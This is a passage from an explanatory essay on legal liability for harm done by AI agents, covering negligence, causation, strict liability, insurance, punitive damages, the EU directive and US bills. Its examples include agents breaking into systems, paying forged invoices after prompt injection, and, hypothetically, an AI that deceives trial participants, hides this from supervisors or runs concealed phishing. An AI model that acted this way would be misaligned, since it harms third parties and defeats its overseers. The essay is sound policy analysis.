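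Whether a contract can limit liability for gross negligence depends partly on the governing law. OpenAI's consumer terms and most of Anthropic's commercial contracts use California law. The California Supreme Court has refused to enforce a release from gross negligence signed for a children's camp, and in 2025 it refused to enforce a damages cap against deliberate wrongs. Neither ruling directly covers a cap on damages for gross negligence in a software contract. Texas law is less settled.

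ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes an exception for "gross negligence or willful misconduct" to the liability cap in OpenAI's business terms. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such exception, although their liability limits apply only as far as the law permits.

A developer that ran sensible tests and missed a rare fault has not been grossly negligent, but one that kept an agent running without a limit or a warning after ten reports of forged invoices might have been. Gross negligence is hard to distinguish from ordinary negligence before a claimant has seen the company's records, and the judge in Calvary's case let the gross negligence claim continue for now because the two differed "only by degree". Delta's attempt to recover more than its contract with CrowdStrike allows may depend on the same distinction.

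### Would the missing precaution have prevented the harm?

Even if the contract doesn't bar the claim, the claimant must still prove causation. This is harder with an agent because it may act differently on a second run. If the furniture maker's expert gives the same agent the same forged invoice, the agent may not pay it.

The expert can deal with this by running the agent many times. Suppose it pays the forger in 300 of 1,000 runs without a stronger instruction to check bank details, and in 200 of 1,000 with it. If the instruction never causes a payment that would not otherwise have happened, it prevents a third of them. The furniture maker loses, because the instruction probably would not have prevented this particular payment. If the instruction cut the number to 100, it would prevent two-thirds, and the furniture maker could win. In general, if the failure rate is a without the precaution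 and b with it, the claimant needs

(a − b)/a > 0.5, so b < a/2.

Courts have used the same arithmetic for drugs. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required the plaintiffs to prove that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

A claimant should therefore choose carefully which missing precaution to base the claim on. A bank's list of approved accounts would have stopped every payment to the forger, so the agent's unpredictability hardly matters. An ordinary approval step is much harder to rely on, because testers in Anthropic's own experiment stopped only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. A developer could cite that figure to argue that the step it left out would probably have made no difference. The claimant's best reply is to propose a better-designed step.

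Herbosch compares these problems to medical malpractice, where a court may not know whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Many states allow recovery for a lost chance of survival, even if that chance was below 50 percent. If a court took that approach and found that a test would have had a 30 percent chance of preventing the furniture maker's $80,000 loss, it would award $24,000 instead of nothing. But courts have mostly limited the approach to medical cases.

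Some claimants will not know whose agent harmed them, as Hugging Face did not at first. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) lists market share liability among the existing doctrines that might apply to AI. Courts used this doctrine in a few cases over a harmful drug that many companies had sold in identical form, making each company pay according to its share of the market. The doctrine fits agents poorly because they differ in design and safeguards, so a log that identifies the agent would help the claimant much more.

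### Logs, disclosure and lost records

To repeat a run, an expert needs the text the model received, its tool calls, the software settings and the exact version of the model. The deployer may hold some of this and the developer the rest. If the developer has retired the model, nobody outside the developer can repeat the run, so a claimant should ask early for an order to preserve the model as well as the logs.

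In discovery, US courts can order the parties to hand over relevant records, and can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. A company can object that complying with a request would cost too much for the size of the claim. That objection will often succeed against a subscriber who lost $3,000, but less often against a business that lost its whole database. Arbitrators usually allow less disclosure than courts do.

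Companies routinely delete logs that a claimant may need as proof, and the law does not penalise every deletion. In federal court, the duty to preserve records starts when a company should expect a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, the judge may order measures to cure the disadvantage to the other side. Unless the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge cannot tell jurors to assume they were unfavourable to the company. A company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, will usually escape a penalty, and the claimant may be unable to prove the case. The claimant can avoid this by promptly sending the company a written demand to preserve the logs.

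### Can a court infer negligence from the accident?

Sometimes a claimant does not need such records. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a man in the street. The man could not say who had dropped it or how, but the English court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the United States, the rule generally allows the claim to reach a jury, which may still find for the defendant.

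Lior's example to Axios of an autonomous car running a red light relies on the same idea. The example works well because the rule against running red lights is clear and a carefully built car should almost never break it. Other crashes are harder to judge. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) quotes a former head of the US road safety agency, who predicted that the difficulty would begin with a crash in which nobody could determine "who or what was at fault".

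Whether an agent's failure suggests negligence also depends on how much care reduces the risk of failure. Suppose one developer in ten is careless. If careless developers' agents fail 20 times as often as careful ones', about 69 percent of failures come from careless developers, and a jury can reasonably infer negligence. If they fail only twice as often, the figure is about 18 percent, and the failure alone is weak evidence of negligence. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI agents.

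Control is another difficulty because one traditional version of the rule requires that the defendant alone controlled whatever caused the harm, and up to four companies and a user may have controlled different parts of an agent. Ramakrishnan prefers the newer version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which applies when the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens because a class of people, including the defendant, was negligent.

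Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction rule. It would let a claimant reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or that clearly violates expectations of safe performance. One reason for the rule is that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models.

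The proposal would help the timber yard, because breaking into a supplier's system is a crime when a person does it. It would help the furniture maker less, because a forged invoice can fool a careful clerk. It would also put some careful developers in front of a jury over failures they could not have prevented, though they could use their test records as a defense. No US court has adopted the proposal for AI models, and claimants would still have to prove causation.

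### Strangers and online platforms

A company has a duty to take care not to damage a stranger's property, so a claim can fail if the company's agent entered a system without damaging it. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass to Intel's computers because they still worked normally. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law offers no remedy when a model repeatedly enters a database without harming it, even if the owner spends heavily on investigating.

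Computer-crime statutes can cover such costs, but they require intent or knowledge and may apply poorly when an agent acts for a user who has an account. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed on a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts on behalf of users. Congress could fill the gap, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability.

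Developers might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Schneier explains that such disputes rest on an older distinction between telephone companies, which are not liable for what callers say, and newspapers, which are liable for what they choose to print. A developer whose agent writes a false accusation looks more like the newspaper, because the developer's own software composed the words.

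The immunity fits even less well when an agent deletes a database or pays a bill, since neither is publishing. In the forged invoice case, the furniture maker is complaining about the payment, not about having received the email, though the developer could argue that the harmful information came from the fraudster. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) supports the distinction between publishing information and other conduct. After a fatal crash at more than 100 miles an hour, parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar their claim about the product's design. Courts have largely not tested how far the immunity covers an agent's own actions.

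The obstacles differ most between those who accepted the terms and those who did not:

| Obstacle | Business customer (furniture maker, $80,000 paid to a forger) | Consumer (subscriber, unwanted $3,000 holiday) | Stranger (timber yard, system entered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss rule | Serious, unless the developer made a careless false statement or another exception applies | Serious, for the same reason | Depends on whether the agent erased data or only looked |
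| Contract terms | Cap, excluded losses and perhaps arbitration | Very low cap, no class action and often arbitration | None with the developer |
| Gross negligence | May lift the cap | May lift the cap | Not needed to avoid a cap |
| Duty of care | Narrow for financial loss | Narrow for financial loss | Clear for damaged property, doubtful for a harmless entry |
| Proof of causation | Has its own logs but needs the developer's | Has few logs and too small a loss to pay an expert | Sees only its own system's records |
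| Inferring negligence | Weak, because a forgery can fool a careful person | Stronger if nobody asked for a purchase | Stronger, because an agent should not break in |
| Platform immunity | Unlikely to apply to a payment | Unlikely to apply to a purchase | Unlikely to apply to an intrusion |

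## Should a company pay even when it took reasonable care?

Suppose the company with the database agent requires approval for every deletion, as it must under the cost-benefit test. On the earlier figures, its agent still destroys two $50,000 databases a year. Because the company took reasonable care, the owners have no negligence claim and bear the $100,000 annual loss themselves, while the company keeps its profit from the agent.

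Losses like these led Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, to question in October 2026 whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents. But the risk that remains after reasonable care is not enough by itself to reject negligence. Careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and US courts still mostly judge drivers by whether they took reasonable care.

The alternative is strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. A claimant would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss and that the law covers that kind of loss, so the economic loss rule could remain a problem. But the timber yard would no longer have to identify a test the developer should have run or a guardrail it should have built.

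### Shavell's argument about how much of an activity to do

The economist Steven Shavell explained the main difference between the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both affect how carefully a company carries on an activity, but only strict liability affects how much of it the company does.

In theory, negligence and strict liability lead a company to take the same precautions. Under either rule, the database company will require approval for deletions but not for every task. Even a strictly liable company would rather pay for one more $50,000 loss than spend another $180,000 to prevent it.

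The rules differ when the company decides how many agents to run. Suppose each agent still causes $100,000 of expected harm to outsiders every year, even with the reasonable precaution. The first agent does the most valuable work, and each additional agent's work is less valuable than the last.

| Agent | Extra profit before any liability | Extra harm to outsiders | Net gain or loss to everyone |
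|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300,000 | $100,000 | +$200,000 |
| Second | $180,000 | $100,000 | +$80,000 |
| Third | $60,000 | $100,000 | –$40,000 |
| Fourth | $20,000 | $100,000 | –$80,000 |

Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the harm, so it runs all four agents and earns $560,000. Outsiders lose $400,000, which leaves a net gain of $160,000. Under strict liability the company runs only the first two, because the third would earn $60,000 and cost $100,000 in compensation. The net gain rises to $280,000.

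A court could reach the same result in negligence by asking whether the company should have run the third agent at all, but courts rarely ask that kind of question. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects them to be just as narrow with AI, asking whether a developer used well-established safety practices but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with such capabilities, given how little anyone knows about controlling them.

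The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the company's profit is the whole benefit of each agent. If the third agent also gave the public $50,000 of benefits that nobody paid for, its benefits would exceed its total costs by $10,000, and strict liability would wrongly stop the company from running it. The second is that victims can do nothing to protect themselves. If a $500 backup would have saved a $50,000 database, a promise of full compensation gives the owner less reason to buy one, so strict liability rules normally need to reduce compensation for careless victims.

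The argument is stronger for strangers than for customers. As Weil points out, harmed users can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which gives the developer some reason to protect them. The timber yard has no such influence because it never bought the agent. The furniture maker did buy it, and could in principle have paid less for a riskier one, although few customers know enough to make that choice.

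### When the company cannot pay

Neither strict liability nor negligence works well if the harm exceeds what the company owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, calls an injurer "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully.

Suppose an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 million. A precaution costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $500,000 of expected damage. But a developer with $20 million in assets cannot lose more than $20 million. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $10,000 a year. Under negligence, it would save the developer $20,000 a year, because a careful company owes nothing. Both savings are far below the precaution's cost, so the developer will skip it under either rule.

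Strict liability can even do worse than negligence here. A developer with $300 million would take the precaution under negligence, where it saves $300,000, but not under strict liability, where it saves only $150,000. Anyone who proposes strict liability for small agent developers therefore also needs a way to ensure that those developers can pay damages.

The usual answer is compulsory insurance. If the law made the developer buy $1 billion of cover, an insurer that understood the risk would charge about $1 million a year, or $500,000 with the precaution. The developer would then spend $200,000 on the precaution to save $500,000 in premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that premiums make a company pay for expected losses in advance and spread the payments over time. The law has to require insurance because a company has little reason to insure against a debt it would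 never pay. The paper cites evidence from environmental liability that the problem is real and that insurance mandates can improve outcomes.

Insurers, however, have been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and advertising and similar claims arising from generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes cover only for the advertising and similar claims, and CG 35 08 applies to policies covering products and completed work. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes systems that learn from data and can produce text or code, so the exclusions would apply to an agent built on a language model. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies,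 which applies to almost any use, development or deployment of AI.

The furniture maker should therefore read its renewal documents before connecting an agent to anything that could flood a neighbour's property. *Acting with AI* notes that some insurers, by contrast, sell policies specifically for AI liability, but warns that insurance alone creates moral hazard, because a company that knows somebody else will pay may take less care. An insurer can counter this by inspecting guardrails and charging less for good ones. But with few past claims to learn from, it may not yet know which guardrails justify a discount.

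### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who has argued most persistently for strict liability, proposes combining it with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and with punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to Harvard College (2026). After the summer's incidents, he argued again in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) that existing law is inadequate.

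An old legal doctrine imposes strict liability for the foreseeable harms of unusual activities that create a high risk even when people take reasonable care (Institute for Law & AI, *Insuring emerging risks*, 2024). The standard examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should extend this doctrine to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Porcaro (2026) made a similar proposal in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

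*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) adds two practical arguments for strict liability. It is easier for courts to apply, because they do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It also rewards research, because a strictly liable developer saves money whenever it finds a new way to prevent harm. Under negligence, a developer that follows established practice is safe from liability and gains little by inventing something better. This second argument suits agents well, since established practice has no complete answer to prompt injection or to models that recognise tests.

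Compensation cannot work for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or destroy the legal system. Weil proposes charging for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

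Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm that the defendant could never practically pay for, judged by what it knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. CP is this plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the defendant could expect to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

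In the clinical trial, CP/CT is 1/100 and the injuries are alike, so S is $20 million. If an agent misread a decimal point on an invoice, preventing that mistake would do almost nothing to prevent catastrophes, so the customer would receive almost no punitive damages. The formula also stops a developer from escaping punitive damages by preventing only the small harms, because fewer small injuries would reduce CT and the same N would be divided among the injuries that remain.

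Current law would not allow such awards in most cases. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges, though he thinks courts or legislatures could change this. The size of the awards is a harder obstacle because the Constitution limits it, and a state legislature cannot remove that limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so a company could owe $2 billion that it does not have.

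A jury would also need an estimate of N, and experts disagree enormously about catastrophic risk. Weil replies that any policy on such risks rests on an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has better information than a regulator because it has seen how a particular system failed. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation, but it is less reassuring to a defendant, who could have read a regulator's rule in advance but learns what a jury will make it pay only after the harm has occurred.

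Finally, the method works only if there are enough smaller incidents, which Weil calls warning shots. Punitive damages can reflect harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if 1,000 warning shots occur for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if ten occur. If warning shots turned out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release. There have been many incidents involving agents in the past year, but it is unclear how many came close to something far worse.

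### Objections to strict liability

Calo's prediction in Axios that courts will not impose strict liability on socially useful AI follows from the doctrine Weil relies on. Under an older version of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, judges were to weigh an activity's value to the community against its dangers. Under the newer version, strict liability applies to activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, but not to activities in common use. More and more businesses use agents, and most of the harm so far has been to data and bank balances. A judge who followed either version would probably not impose strict liability for a purchasing agent. Strict liability is much more plausible for an experimental hacking model running without its usual safeguards.

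The federal appeals decision in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) suggests another reason for caution. Thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law could therefore deal with it. The same is true of many agent accidents. PocketOS would have kept its data if Railway had delayed the deletion by 48 hours, and a court could call that omission careless without a new rule. Strict liability makes the most difference to failures that would happen even with cheap guardrails in place, and nobody yet knows how common those are.

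Dickinson opposes statutes written for a particular technology and thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". This is an argument against a special statute for AI agents, but not necessarily against strict liability. The strict liability rule for dynamite is general judge-made law, and Dickinson treats true strict liability as one of the options still open.

The concern about innovation arises partly because an agent can help people who never pay for it. Its developer then already has too little incentive to build it, and making the developer pay for every harm reduces that incentive further. Weil proposes rewarding the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose uncompensated losses on strangers. He also argues that strict liability slows a developer only when the expected harm approaches the expected benefit, which is when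 society should want it to slow down. This approach works if courts assess harm accurately and governments pay the subsidies; otherwise, some useful agents will disappear.

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that separate state liability rules would put small firms at a disadvantage and that judges lack the expertise to apply the rules consistently. Weil replies that strict liability has no compliance steps that could vary between states, since the company simply pays for the harm. But a small developer would still have to buy insurance, and an insurer that knows little about agents may charge it a high price because it has no track record, rather than because its agent is dangerous. A large developer could cover its own losses instead. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by tying the amount of compulsory insurance to what an agent can do, so that a scheduling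 tool with no payment access would need very little.

Strict liability suits open-weight models poorly because their developers often earn nothing from users and so cannot add the cost of accidents to a price. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable even when somebody does harm with a modified copy. He accepts that liability cannot cover indirect effects, such as when a published model helps rivals catch up and so pushes another company to release its own product too early. He suggests some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

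Ramakrishnan shares the worry that liability discourages developers from looking for risks. Strict liability would ease one form of this worry, because a developer's test records cannot be used to prove fault if fault does not matter. The developer also has good reason to look for dangers, since it will pay for the harm whether or not it looked. Weil's punitive damages would bring back some of the problem, because N depends partly on what the developer knew.

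### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted a form of strict liability that expressly covers software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers AI systems, including those that customers use through the cloud. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anybody was careless.

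A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people can be expected to use the product, its effect on other connected products, any ability to keep learning after sale, and safety-related cybersecurity requirements. If an agent learns from months of use to skip a confirmation, the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the agent behaved safely on the day of sale.

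This test is less strict than liability for dynamite. An agent that fails once in 22,500 tasks will eventually harm somebody, but a court must still decide whether people are entitled to expect better. Claimants can get some help from a 2015 pacemaker ruling by the EU's highest court. It held that an individual device could count as defective without proof that it had the fault, because devices of the same model had an abnormally high risk of failure. Every copy of a given version of an agent's software is the same, so evidence that the version fails unusually often could help everyone who used it.

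Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot use the usual defence that a defect appeared only after the sale if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a security update, while the product was within the manufacturer's control. This rule goes further than the American duty to warn. The manufacturer is not liable if the owner failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. An attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so a developer whose defective agent followed a hacker's hidden instruction would still owe the victim full compensation.

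Claimants also get help with proof. Once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the company does not disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

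The court also presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. This comes close to the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt, but it is set by legislation.

The company has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within the company's control. Member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence would not cover prompt injection in general, which is thoroughly documented, but a developer might use it for an entirely new kind of failure. The company cannot limit its liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a valid claim.

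The directive's main weakness in dealing with harm from agents is that it covers a narrow range of losses. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them.

| Loss, if a defective agent caused it in the EU | Covered? |
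|---|---|
| A passer-by's broken leg after an agent bursts a water pipe | Yes |
| A family's photographs, deleted with no backup | Yes |
| The furniture maker's $80,000 payment | No, because the claimant is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| The timber yard's erased orders | No, because the claimant is a company and the data are professional |
| The laboratory's $10 million of flooded equipment | No, because it is professional property |
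| The subscriber's unwanted $3,000 holiday | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive would therefore not cover most of the losses that agents have caused so far. It will matter more as people give agents control of home devices, medicines and vehicles.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. Until a state enacts a directive, one private party generally cannot sue another under it. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or perhaps sue the state for the delay.

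A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped companies such as the furniture maker. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year. Businesses that lose money through somebody else's agent still depend on each country's contract and negligence rules.

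### Florida v. OpenAI

The clearest American example of a suit brought under both rules concerns ChatGPT's conversations. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and harmed children. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for a design defect and strict liability for failure to warn.

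The negligence count alleges that OpenAI did not design a safe product, test it adequately or warn of its risks. If OpenAI proved that its testing was reasonable, much of that count would fail. The design-defect count could survive because it does not require proof of carelessness. It alleges that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that its dangers outweighed its benefits.

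How much this second route adds depends on the state. *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product law moved the test for design defects towards weighing risks against benefits, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Florida's Supreme Court declined to follow that change in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the consumer expectations test. The complaint also proposes safer alternative designs, but one of them, that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists and done more safety testing, is in substance a negligence argument.

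Florida first has to show that ChatGPT is a product. The complaint says it is, but elsewhere describes chatbots as providing "an online service", which OpenAI's lawyers will quote. The state can cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product claims over a chatbot could continue where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That reasoning would apply more easily to a purchasing agent, because its harmful act is a payment rather than the expression of an idea.

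The state is seeking damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law, and court orders against several practices. OpenAI could win because the state fails to prove causation or because the attorney general has no right to recover for harm to citizens. In either case, the courts might never decide which liability rule suits AI.

### Bills to extend liability or limit it

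The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the product question by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue developers under federal law. It combines both approaches. Claims over design and warnings would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care, but a developer could also be liable for selling a system in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. The bill would also stop developers from using contract terms to waive their liability. According to Law360, the senators who made the later bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability want it to cover the users of advanced models as well as the makers.

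A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, is narrower. Weil, who helped to design it, gives an example in which a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done, so reasonable care by the user would not have revealed it. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that the conduct would be a civil wrong if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The model developer would then have to pay, however careful it had been. If the wrong normally requires a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the AI system had the state of mind a jury would infer if a person had acted similarly, but the developer could rebut that presumption.

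The bill would help the timber yard if nobody could have expected the purchasing agent to break in. But it would help less as incidents accumulate and more people learn that agents break into systems, because a model developer could more easily argue that the agent developer should have foreseen the intrusion. If that argument succeeded, the yard would be back to an ordinary negligence claim against the agent developer.

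Other bills would reduce liability in return for safety measures. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. In principle, immunity encourages disclosure because what companies reveal is less likely to be used as evidence against them.

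Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools with clients. The developer would have to publish the model's specifications and limitations, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. A purchasing clerk is not that kind of professional, so the bill would not cover the forged invoice. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, came closer to a true safety standard. State-approved private bodies would have certified AI models, and certification would have given the developer a defence to claims for injury and property damage. The bill stalled in committee.

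A safe harbour for certified agents would change negligence law considerably. Compliance with a standard is now evidence of care, but a jury can still find that the standard was too low. Under a safe harbour, the certifier's decision would be final even if a cheap precaution was missing, and the victims of a certified agent would bear the whole loss. That might be acceptable if the standard were demanding and kept up to date, and if developers paid into a fund for those victims. Without the fund, a safe harbour would leave more victims uncompensated, which is the problem strict liability is meant to solve.

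Congress has passed neither the AI LEAD Act nor the RISE Act. Its current term ends on 3 January 2027, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
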